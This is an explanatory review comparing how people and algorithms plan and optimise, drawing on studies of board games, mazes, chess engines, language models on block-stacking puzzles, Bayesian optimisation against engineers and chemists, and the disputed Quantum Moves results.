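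Participants in all three groups tended to stop considering a sequence once it reached a large loss. They could accept the loss in three-step problems, but often missed the same opportunity when it came deeper in a five-step problem. A model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model assumed that people could give up on a sequence at any step, with a separate probability for steps that brought a large loss, and that they were drawn to boxes that had brought good rewards before. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of giving up was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

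Participants weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but this loss aversion did not account for the pruning. They were no less likely to prune in the groups where doing so greatly worsened their results, so Huys and colleagues describe pruning as a reflex.

People seem more flexible when they can see what further thought might gain them. In a later series of experiments, participants planned a three-step route through a web of locations with hidden rewards of −10 to +10. They could click on a location to reveal its reward, but every click meant a three-second wait. The experimenters could follow the search click by click and compare it with the best possible policy, which stops when another click is unlikely to be worth the wait. Psychologists call planning resource-rational when it in this way balances the quality of a plan against the time and effort spent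 thinking. Participants earned about 0.9 points less per trial than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking would have earned.

Participants also changed their search to suit the problem. They tended to check the first step of several paths when large gains and losses could occur only on that step, and to follow one path to its end when these could occur only on the last step. Both patterns resemble the best policy. But participants were biased towards starting at the beginning. In a version where they could click anywhere, 92% of their clicks followed the order of travel, compared with 76% under the best policy.

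These results are compatible with the reflex if giving up at a large loss is a habit that usually saves effort. The clicking task also strains memory less, because the revealed rewards stay on the screen. Its three-second wait may be a poor substitute for the effort of thinking.

### Inferring depth from moves

Researchers can't observe a board-game player's search directly, so they infer it from the player's moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, which allows deep planning, but it is simple enough to model.

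The model scores a position by counting patterns such as unfinished rows. It then extends the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both players, scores the new positions, and repeats this many times. It drops moves with poor scores and sometimes fails to count a pattern, which lets it reproduce human mistakes. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to match a particular player's choices as closely as possible. They then measured that player's planning depth as the length of the sequence the fitted model ranked best.

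The model predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, on a board with up to 36 free squares. Its search also correlated with how long people thought and where they looked, which suggests that it captures something of how people plan as well as which moves they choose.

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total, although they played faster in later sessions. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth grew by a similar amount among 1,000 people who played the game in a mobile app, over their first 100 games.

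Planning deeper did not always improve play. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and with more time they planned deeper but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra depth.

The evidence that depth grows is stronger than the evidence for the model's estimate of four to six moves. The model often kept searching after its choice had settled, and adding a rule to stop sooner lowered the estimate. The later moves in a line are also only loosely planned, so a depth of six does not mean that a player has six definite moves in mind.

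People who have never played a game may barely search at all. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all new to them, in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged how likely the first player was to win. A model that simulated about six games, looking one move ahead at each turn, explained 81% of the variation in these judgements. Given the noise in people's answers, no model could have explained much more than about 82%. A version that searched about five moves deep explained 65%, although it examined roughly 500 times as many positions.

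The one-move model also generally matched how beginners played. This need not contradict the estimate of four to six moves in four-in-a-row, because those players had practised for at least one session and the two models evaluate positions differently. A model with a better evaluation can produce the same move with a shallower search.

### Puzzles that require a minimum depth

Another approach is to design puzzles that a shallow planner cannot solve. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked people to draw a path through a grid on their phones. Players had 60 seconds to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. In some of the 90 puzzles, a player could succeed by always going to the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and a player had to plan up to eight gems ahead.

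The researchers compared each player's path, up to the first time they turned back, with the paths of eight planners that looked from one to eight gems ahead. At every level of difficulty, the shallowest planner that could solve the puzzle matched people best. People therefore seem to plan only as far ahead as a puzzle requires.

The whole grid was visible, so a player who spotted a dead end at a glance could avoid it without comparing long paths. This may explain the depth of eight gems, which seems far more than a person can hold in mind given the working-memory limits described earlier. The analysis also left out 95 of the 160 recruits because they had tried fewer than 80 puzzles, and those who persisted may have been better planners than those who gave up.

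### Leaving out parts of a maze

People can also simplify a problem before they start searching. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that a person planning a route through a maze keeps only some of its obstacles in mind. They value each simplified version of the maze as

result of using its plan in the real maze − number of obstacles included.

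Suppose a person loses one point for each wasted step and one point for each wall they remember while planning. Someone who ignores all the obstacles plans a route straight into a wall and wastes five steps. Remembering that wall would lose them one point instead of five, so it is worth doing. Remembering a wall far from any sensible route would lose them a point without saving any steps.

To test this, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ratings were generally higher for obstacles that were worth including according to the formula. Because people might just notice whatever lies close to their path, a further experiment with 78 people used mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. The obstacles vanished before people started to move, and afterwards they had to say which of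 two obstacles had been there. The formula accounted for their memories better than any of ten alternatives, which included visual cues and models of ordinary search.

The formula describes which simplification is best but not how people find it, a question Ho and colleagues leave open. Seven obstacles allow 128 simplified mazes, and planning a route through each would take far more effort than solving the full maze once. People may learn from experience which kinds of obstacle tend to matter, much as chess players learn which pieces to look at.

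### Chess with and without search

In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players but did not search much deeper. Later estimates vary. Eluchans and colleagues cite studies in which top players looked an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead, with a maximum of about 7 to 9, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. These figures depend on how much of their thinking players put into words and on the position, since a forced sequence is much easier to follow than one with many good replies.

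If grandmasters are not stronger mainly because they search deeper, they must be better at choosing which moves to examine. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes a theory that experts memorise typical groups of pieces, called chunks, and link each one with the moves that usually suit it. When players recognise a chunk, a few promising moves come to mind, and they never consider most of the other 30 moves.

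In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) ask whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that the two are hard to separate. Stronger players remembered the relevant patterns better, and van Opheusden and colleagues propose that this lets them evaluate positions faster and so search deeper in the same time.

Early chess programs relied far more on search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking 729 million lines takes less than four seconds. Checking every line ten moves ahead would take 34 days, but perfectly ordered alpha–beta pruning would cut this to a quarter of a second. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that human experts examine far fewer positions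 than such programs.

A program can also play chess well with no explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest prediction. It reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

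Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. People tend to resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on and may benefit when the network makes aimless moves instead of finishing the game. Programs may also take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes, and the two ratings come from largely separate groups of players. The network also used a little search. When it rated all five of its best moves as almost certain to win and a check with the chess engine Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them.

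They also ran a tournament between programs, some of which used the same kind of network with and without search. The ratings below can be compared with one another but not with the online rating against people.

| Program | Search during the game | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| Network by Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 |
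| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

Search added 478 rating points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, so each program would be expected to score about 93% against the same program without search. Good evaluation can replace much of the search, but search still makes a strong evaluator much stronger.

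The network's skill also depends on search done before the game. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to score 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, which would take a single processor about 24 years. The network condenses these scores into a quick judgement. Expert players do something similar when years of practice let them dismiss a move at once, although they learn from far fewer games and still search the remaining moves. Other training methods can produce better judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes one such network, which Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge plays better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation.

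### Stacking blocks

Most tests of planning by language models use puzzles without an opponent. The standard one is Blocksworld, in which the solver has to rearrange towers of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a tower. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses problems with three to five blocks. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so a program can check them all almost instantly.

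Fifty people each tried one of these problems, and 39 produced a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were as short as possible, although participants weren't asked for the shortest. GPT-4, the best language model at the time, solved 34% of 600 problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and relations with misleading or random words, it solved 4% or less. They concluded that the model relied on familiar patterns in the text. They did not test people on the renamed problems, which might well have confused them too.

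Classical planners easily solved both versions. A classical planner is a general program that takes a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. The names don't affect its search. One planner, LPG, needed an average of only 16 search steps on these problems.

Language models have improved a lot since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared them with classical planners on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of problem, including block-stacking with up to 477 blocks. Any valid plan counted as a solution. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won events at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

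| System | All tasks (of 360) | Block-stacking (of 45) | All tasks with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 35 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 28 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 26 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 29 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single planner, and only 14 fewer when the names were disguised. It often recognised block-stacking from its structure alone, so its training may have helped even with the names disguised. But in the four kinds of problem it never recognised, disguising the names reduced its total by only seven tasks. Smaller models can still do badly. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) lists the open model Gemma 4 12B's block-stacking results among those for models with low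 success rates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the classical planners only when each planner is counted separately. The three planners have different strengths, and using the best one for each kind of problem would solve 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. The planners are also far cheaper to run, because each uses a single processor core and typically finishes within seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

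A long plan does not always require deep search. Corrêa and colleagues found that in block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This always works and requires almost no looking ahead, but the plan is often longer than necessary. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) measured plan length in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. In their main tasks, the solver had to build one tower from goal blocks that started in separate towers, with the bottom one already on the table. The shortest plan then has

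2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions, where lifting a block and putting it down count separately. If three goal blocks have 2, 3 and 1 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 12 + 4 = 16 actions. A solver can find it by uncovering one goal block at a time and adding it to the new tower.

In a series of tasks with increasing numbers of goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58%, but only 21% with a shortest plan. It found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. An exact planner solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. But both planners search without any special knowledge of blocks. A short program written for these tasks could produce the shortest plan every time by following the steps above.

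The simple method is not enough when two goal blocks start in the same tower, because moving one can affect the best way to reach the other. Gemini again solved about 58% of these tasks, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues think that it switched to a less efficient way of clearing the towers and so missed the order of moves that would have saved work later.

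## Who finds a good setting in fewer trials when the function is unknown?

With a black-box function, a solver can only try an input and see the score, whereas a player of a board game or block-stacking puzzle can work out what a move will do before making it. A trial may use up a silicon wafer or a day in the laboratory, so the best solver is usually the one that needs the fewest trials.

The answer depends on the number of variables and on what each side knows beforehand. On hidden curves with one variable, students did better than 24 algorithms by one measure. On a simulated chip-making process with 11 variables, an expert engineer beat nearly every run of three algorithms that knew nothing about the process. But an algorithm that took over from the engineer partway through halved the cost. On a chemical reaction, expert chemists needed more experiments than a program whose makers had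 tuned it on similar reactions.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

In most of these comparisons, the computer uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of the results so far, then refits the model with the new result. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score m(x) for every possible input x and a standard deviation s(x) that measures the uncertainty of the prediction. Nearby trials influence a prediction more than distant ones, and uncertainty grows with distance from the inputs already tried.

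A common rule then picks the input with the highest value of

m(x) + κ × s(x),

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts in an input's favour. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 10, and the first two trials scored 56 at setting 2 and 62 at setting 5. Before any trials, the model put every score at 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and it assumes that scores vary smoothly over distances of about 2. Compare two settings nobody has tried. At 6 the model predicts about 60 with a standard deviation of 4.4, and at 9 it predicts about 52 with a standard deviation of 9.9. With κ = 1 the totals are about 65 and 61, so 6 is the better choice. With κ = 2 they are about 69 and 71, so 9 is.

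If the trial at 9 goes badly, the predictions for nearby settings fall and become more certain, and later trials move elsewhere. Another popular rule, expected improvement, picks the setting with the largest average improvement over the best score so far, counting any result that doesn't beat that score as zero. Both rules take far more computation per trial than guessing, but that hardly matters when a trial costs $1,000.

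### A thousand dials

If each variable has ten levels, d variables have 10^d combinations, so 11 variables have 100 billion. Testing all 100 billion at $1,000 a trial would cost $100 trillion.

John Wentworth's blog post *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization* explains why trial and error slows down as the number of variables grows, even when the solver doesn't try to test every possibility. The bacterium E. coli finds food by swimming in a random direction, continuing if the food gets stronger and turning if it doesn't. This works in a puddle, which has three dimensions. In a problem with n variables, one direction gives the fastest improvement, and the n − 1 directions at right angles to it give none. A solver who tries them one after another makes useful progress on about 1/n of the steps, so with 1,000 variables about 99.9% of the effort is wasted. Someone who repaired a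 bridge this way would change hundreds or thousands of sound struts before reaching the weak one, while an engineer who can see which strut fails first would replace only that one. Wentworth concludes that people have to understand how the parts of a large system interact and divide it into smaller problems.

Readers of the post objected that a step in a random direction turns every dial a little. With n dials, such a step typically makes about 1/√n of the progress of a step straight downhill, which is 3% for 1,000 dials instead of 0.1%. Wentworth agreed with the calculation but replied that it helps only when the difficulty of a change depends on its straight-line length. This is the case for a swimming bacterium but rarely for a design problem, where the variables have different units and there is no natural step size.

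The argument is weaker when the effective dimension is low, because difficulty depends more on the effective dimension than on the number of dials. If only one dial out of 1,000 matters, a solver can find its best level by turning all the dials together, as in the diagonal search described earlier. This doesn't work for the bridge, because changing every strut at once would almost certainly weaken some of them.

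Bayesian optimisation makes better use of its trials than blind search, but it also becomes less effective as variables are added. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, two random inputs are typically about 0.4 apart with one variable and 1.4 apart with 11. Each trial then gives little information about most other inputs, unless the model can learn or assume that some variables hardly matter.

### Clicking on a hidden curve

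The best-known laboratory comparison uses a single variable. In *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, Borji and Itti (2013) gave 23 students, none of whom studied mathematics or engineering, a blank screen that hid a curve. Clicking at any horizontal position showed the curve's height there, and the students had to find the highest point in as few clicks as possible. They gained 10 or 20 points for finding it, lost the same number for missing it, and lost one point for each click. Over 25 functions, they averaged 12.8 clicks and found the highest point 74% of the time.

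Borji and Itti ran 24 algorithms on the same functions. The students did better than all of them if success rate and number of trials count equally, though versions of Bayesian optimisation came close. An algorithm called DIRECT divides the range into smaller and smaller intervals. It succeeded more often than the students once it had 30 or more trials, but did worse with as few trials as they used. Some other algorithms needed up to a thousand times as many trials as the students.

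Whether the students or DIRECT did better therefore depends on the size of the prize relative to the points deducted per click. If each click deducts one point, a program that always succeeds in 30 clicks would lose 10 points per curve with a prize of 20, while the average student would lose about 3. With a prize of 100, the program would gain 70 points and the student about 35. The program does better for any prize above 33 points.

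The students' advantage also required curves on which the value at one point helps predict the values nearby. On a function that was flat except for a single spike, they used 16.5 clicks and succeeded 26% of the time. Clicking at 16 or 17 evenly spaced positions would have landed close enough to the spike about a third of the time.

A problem with one variable is also very small. The curves were 600 units wide and a click succeeded if it landed within 6 units of the highest point, so 50 evenly spaced clicks were certain to include a success. With the same width and margin for each variable, a grid would need 2,500 trials for two variables and about 5 × 10^18 for 11. People who do very well with one variable could therefore still fail with 11.

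Larger experiments have stayed in one or two dimensions. Charley Wu and colleagues showed 241 people grids of up to 121 tiles, each hiding a number of points, and allowed far fewer clicks than there were tiles. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, players gradually noticed that neighbouring tiles had similar values and used this to choose where to click. The model that best predicted their choices combined generalisation from nearby tiles with a bonus for unfamiliar ones, much like the rule with κ above. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (2023), 281 people aged 5 to 55 made 25 choices each on an 8 × 8 grid. Modelling their behaviour required generalisation, a bonus for unfamiliar tiles and some randomness. Researchers who used functions of two variables also found that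 a Gaussian process described people's searches reasonably well.

Most of these experiments test which algorithm best resembles people, not whether people or algorithms find a good setting in fewer trials. The algorithms also resemble individual people less closely than the averages suggest. Sandholtz et al. (2021) compared several versions of Bayesian optimisation with individual participants' choices, and for many participants none of the original versions fitted well.

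Even with one variable, researchers often cannot say how far people fall short of the best possible search. Participants in *Space Exploration* (2026) paid a fixed cost to uncover each of 100 prizes in a row and kept the largest one they found. They knew the maximum difference between neighbouring prizes. If that limit were 5 cents, a 50-cent prize at position 47 would mean that the prize at position 49 was between 40 and 60 cents. The rule is simple, but the paper quotes two other researchers' warning that the best policy for searching among related options is still "daunting and largely open".

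### Engineers and algorithms in a chip-making game

Engineers at Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, tested a much larger problem. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the game they built, in which a plasma etches a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide. The player sets 11 variables, such as pressure, gas flows and temperature. A simulator then returns six measurements and a picture of the hole, and the player wins when all six meet their targets.

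Each combination of settings, or recipe, had a simulated cost of $1,000, and each batch of recipes added another $1,000. These charges were based on real costs, since a wafer experiment costs over a thousand dollars. Kanarik and colleagues put the chance that a random recipe meets the target at 0.003%. That figure is rough, because it corresponds to about one success in 35,000 recipes.

Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people with no relevant experience played. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Three versions of Bayesian optimisation also played, 100 times each, starting with 32 recipes spread across the whole search space. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less than the best engineer spent. The researchers stopped nearly all the others at $105,000,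 but they let one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

The game's prices put the algorithms at a disadvantage. Engineers ordered an average of four recipes per batch, at $1,250 per recipe, while the algorithms ordered one at a time after their opening recipes, at $2,000 each. At these rates, $105,000 buys 84 recipes for an engineer and, if the opening 32 form a single batch, 68 for an algorithm. The algorithms also did not use the pictures. Sixteen more recipes would probably not have closed such a wide gap. However, the benchmark was the best result among nine people, and because most runs stopped there, the experiment cannot show how the algorithms compare with an average engineer.

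Kanarik's group then had the best engineer start the job and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to a chosen handover point and searched only within narrower ranges the engineer had picked. The table shows how often each method beat $105,000 when the engineer handed over at the earliest of five points.

| Method | Without the engineer | After the earliest handover |
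|---|---|---|
| Random recipes | under 0.2% | 13% (narrower ranges only) |
| Bayesian optimisation with a linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Bayesian optimisation with separate models of good and bad recipes | 2% | 43% |
| Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

Much of the engineer's contribution came from the narrower ranges. Random guessing within them succeeded about as often as the best algorithm did without help. The engineer in effect removed most of the search space before the algorithm began, in line with Wentworth's argument.

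Handing over a little later, at the third of the five points, worked best. The version with a Gaussian process then had a median total cost of $52,000, about half what the engineer spent working alone. With later handovers the total rose again, because the engineer's extra recipes cost money without helping the algorithm much. But Kanarik and colleagues found the best point by trying all five on a game the engineer had already finished. An engineer on a real project would have to guess when to stop, and handing over at the first point would have raised the cost more often than it lowered it.

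### Changing one thing at a time

The engineers made quick progress at first but then struggled to bring all six measurements to their targets at the same time. They changed only one or two variables in 95% of their recipes, which helps show what caused a change in the results but makes it hard to fix one measurement without worsening another.

Suppose one more unit of power widens the top and bottom of a hole by 2 nanometres each, while one more unit of gas widens the top by 2 and the bottom by 1. The top is already right and the bottom is 1 nanometre too narrow. Changing the power or the gas alone moves the top off its target. Adding a unit of power and removing a unit of gas leaves the top unchanged and widens the bottom by 1 nanometre. With 11 variables and six targets, many such combinations are possible, and few people could work them out in their heads.

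Heck, Vuculescu and colleagues (2017) faced the same difficulty in a real experiment in Aarhus, described in *Remote optimization of an ultra-cold atoms experiment by experts and citizen scientists*. They wanted to collect as many atoms as possible in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. Laser beams and a magnetic field hold the atoms and gradually weaken, letting the hottest ones escape. The solver chooses the curves that set the strength of the beams and the field over time, so the number of variables depends on how many points describe each curve.

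The physicists started from four standard set-ups and adjusted one variable at a time. This gave four separate solutions, none of which seemed to allow further improvement. But when they changed the size of the trap and raised the laser intensity to match, they found a continuous path of good solutions between two of the four. Varying three quantities together led to a better solution than their previous best, which had looked like a local optimum only because they had been changing one variable at a time.

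A team of theorists then ran an algorithm on the experiment over the internet. The algorithm built each curve from a few randomly chosen components and replaced them from time to time, so it could explore many directions with only a few variables at a time. Within about 100 trials, it found a setting that produced over 20% more atoms than the best standard set-up.

Members of the public also controlled the experiment, through a game that showed the settings as three coloured curves. In one version, teams of five played 13 rounds in about an hour, and each player made one submission per round, for a total of 65 trials. All but one team reached a million atoms. In an open version, about 500 players submitted 7,577 solutions in a week, and the best yielded about 2.8 million atoms, a record for the laboratory.

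The record does not mean that the players beat the algorithm. They had many more trials, spread over 19 sessions with different rules, and could control the loading of the atoms, which the algorithm could not. Heck and colleagues accept that these differences rule out a direct comparison.

The team game does show how people searched. About 80% of the algorithm's trials scored within 20% of its best result so far, while 60% of the players' trials differed from their own best so far by more than 20%. Players far behind their team's best solution tended to make large changes, and those near the top made small ones, so a team could refine a good solution while some members looked elsewhere. Most players could not have relied on knowledge of atomic physics. One top player, a microwave engineer, described using general experience of adjusting systems without understanding how they work inside.

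### Chemists against a program tuned on other reactions

Chemists face a similar problem when they choose reaction conditions, such as solvent and temperature, to get as much product as possible. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) had expert chemists and engineers from universities and industry play an online game based on real laboratory experiments with a palladium-catalysed reaction. On average, Bayesian optimisation needed fewer experiments than the experts, and its results were more consistent.

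The program started with prior information, so this result is less opposed to the chip-making result than it looks. Shields and colleagues had developed the program on published data from six other palladium-catalysed reactions, which they used to choose settings such as how smoothly yields vary in the model. The program could also use chemical information about the ingredients. The simplest encoding gives each solvent its own variable, equal to 1 if the reaction uses it and 0 otherwise. All solvents are then equally different from one another, so a good result with one does not raise the predicted yield for a similar solvent more than for any other. Shields and colleagues also computed over 1,000 properties for each reaction, including the shapes and charges of the molecules. With these, the model can place similar ingredients close together and use results from one to predict results for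 another.

The search space may matter too. In *A multi-objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization*, a related program chose among 1,728 combinations of conditions for each of two starting materials. After 15 experiments in one case and 24 in the other, it had done better than earlier campaigns run by people. Twenty-four random choices from a list that size have about a 21% chance of including at least one of the best 1%, whereas random recipes almost never worked in the chip-making game. The earlier campaigns were not part of a contest with the same budget, so they are a weaker benchmark than the players in Shields's game.

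The chip-making game fits well with the pattern that knowledge helps early and systematic search helps late, as does DIRECT's success after 30 trials. But an algorithm can also supply the early knowledge. Kanarik and colleagues suggest building an engineer's knowledge into the algorithm from the start, which would allow an earlier handover from engineer to algorithm or could compete with the handover method altogether.

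Knowledge can also pass from the program to people. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune four variables for growing thin films, then used the results to derive a rule that a person could follow. An experimenter who adjusted one variable at a time, with no optimisation program, came close to the program's best film after 58 runs. The rule then suggested adjusting the temperature and the oxygen flow together. The count of 58 excludes the program's earlier trials, so it is better evidence of the rule's value than of how quickly a person would succeed without it.

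A language model might supply some of an expert's knowledge, since its training text includes much published chemistry and engineering. A fair test would use a process whose results had never been published, with the same prices and the same number of recipes per batch for the model, the engineers and a standard Bayesian optimiser. Each could then choose the early recipes, with the same algorithm choosing the rest.

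## Did players of scientific games beat the algorithms?

In 2016, the Aarhus research group that later let the public control its cold-atom experiment reported in Nature that players of an online game, Quantum Moves, had succeeded at a problem where computers failed. The program used for comparison turned out to contain a mistake, and the group retracted the paper in 2020. Claims about two biology games have held up better. Players of Foldit, who fold and design proteins, and of Eterna, who design RNA molecules, did better than leading programs of the time on some tasks. Programs have improved enormously since then.

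### Carrying an atom without spilling it

Some designs for a quantum computer store information in single atoms and move them with a tightly focused laser beam called an optical tweezer. The beam holds an atom roughly as a bowl holds water, and an abrupt movement makes the atom slosh. The atom must settle by the end of the trip, or the calculation goes wrong. The trip also has to be quick, because outside disturbances soon destroy the information.

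In the Quantum Moves level BringHomeWater, a fixed tweezer holds an atom, which appears on the screen as liquid in a well. The player drags a second tweezer to the atom, picks the atom up and carries it back to a target area. Moving the cursor sideways changes the tweezer's position, and moving it up or down changes the beam's strength. The game runs about 30,000 times slower than the real process, so an attempt typically lasts ten seconds.

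The path the player draws is a candidate solution, and a simulation of the atom scores it. The score, called fidelity, measures how closely the atom's final state matches the intended one, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The researchers wanted at least 0.999. This is easy with plenty of time but impossible below some minimum duration, so they ranked methods by the shortest duration at which each reached 0.999. Durations for this game are given in its own unit, 0.39 milliseconds.

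Project leader Jacob Sherson described the search as equivalent to a 1,000-dimensional problem, according to Undark's *Humans Beat Computers in Quantum Research*. The count depends on the time step. With the group's step of 0.002, a path lasting 0.2 has 100 steps, each with a position and a strength, which makes 200 decision variables. A later critic used 40 steps and a fixed strength, which leaves 40 variables. Neither number is a good measure of the difficulty, because neighbouring steps in a good path are closely related. The Aarhus group eventually described good starting paths with only three numbers.

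### The claim of 2016

*Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015), the preprint of the Nature paper, compared about 12,000 attempts by 300 players with a program called KASS. The program started from about 2,400 partly random paths and improved each by local search. It used about 740 million trials in all and reached a fidelity of 0.999 at durations as short as 0.29.

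Most players' attempts were worse than the program's. A few were better at short durations, although their fidelity was well short of perfect. The researchers then used players' paths as starting points for a local search, which reached a fidelity of 0.999 at a duration of 0.20. They simplified the best of these results into a path with three adjustable numbers, and a search that started from such paths reduced the duration to 0.19.

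Sørensen and colleagues concluded that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". They also credited players with exploring two strategies. In one, the tweezer stops short of the atom, which crosses into it by quantum tunnelling. In the other, the tweezer moves past the atom and shovels it back. Sherson told Science News, in *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*, that the games forced people to form "a quantum intuition".

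### A few seconds on a laptop

The physicist Dries Sels doubted that the problem was hard. In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017), he tried one of the simplest methods available. His program divides the path into 40 steps, allows 128 tweezer positions at each, and starts with random positions. It then goes through the steps in random order. At each step, it tries all 128 positions while holding the other 39 steps fixed, and keeps the best. It repeats this until no single change improves the result.

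One pass through the path requires calculating 40 × 128 = 5,120 scores, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. Many of the 100 random starts that Sels tested needed only about four passes, and the slowest needed 22. At a duration of 0.1, which is too short for a perfect transfer, the program got stuck at many different local optima, but all 100 runs finished with similar fidelities, between 0.531 and 0.536.

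Sels also estimated the minimum duration with ordinary mechanics. An atom in an accelerating tweezer is pushed back like a passenger in an accelerating car. The tweezer can hold it only while the acceleration stays below A/(mσ√e), where A is the beam's strength, m is the atom's mass, σ is the beam's width and e is about 2.718. A smooth trip of length L that starts and ends at rest and lasts a time T has a peak acceleration of 6L/T². The duration therefore has to satisfy

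T > √(6mLσ√e / A).

With the game's values, the formula gives 0.092 to 0.102, close to where fidelity rises steeply in the simulations. It contains nothing from quantum mechanics. Players may have done reasonably well because the atom behaves much like water in a bowl, so they could rely on everyday intuition. In the journal version of *Stochastic gradient ascent outperforms gamers in the Quantum Moves game*, Sels (2018) proposed testing this explanation with a modified task.

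Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus, repeated and extended this work in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019). Grønlund added gradient ascent, which makes the small change to all the variables that would raise the score fastest, and wrote a new version of the Krotov algorithm, the standard method on which KASS was based. From random starts, all three methods clearly beat every player.

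| Method | Shortest duration with a fidelity of 0.999 |
|---|---|
| KASS, as first reported (Sørensen and colleagues) | 0.29 |
| Local search from players' paths (Sørensen and colleagues) | 0.20 |
| Local search from three-number paths (Sørensen and colleagues) | 0.19 |
| Gradient ascent from random paths (Grønlund) | 0.20 |
| Gradient ascent from a straight-line path (Grønlund) | 0.16 |
| Sels's step-by-step method from random paths (Grønlund) | 0.16 |

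Grønlund had to infer some settings from the game and allowed a beam strength of up to 160, while the original program's limit was 150. By Sels's formula, the stronger beam shortens the minimum duration by only about 3%, which is too little to explain the difference between 0.19 and 0.16. Sels's method also worked on the modified task, in which the atom has to finish in a quantum combination of its starting state and its target state. Its results varied more from run to run on that task, where everyday intuition about water would probably help a player less.

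Mølmer and Sherson (2019), in *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems*, replied that the critics had missed the point. They wrote that the Nature paper never said players could solve the problem precisely, and that its key finding was that players' paths were useful as starting points for algorithms or as a guide to simpler descriptions of good paths. The paper did report those uses, but it also said that purely numerical methods failed. A starting point is only useful if it leads to better results than one that is easier to obtain. In Grønlund's tests, random paths had done as well as players' paths, and a straight line had done better.

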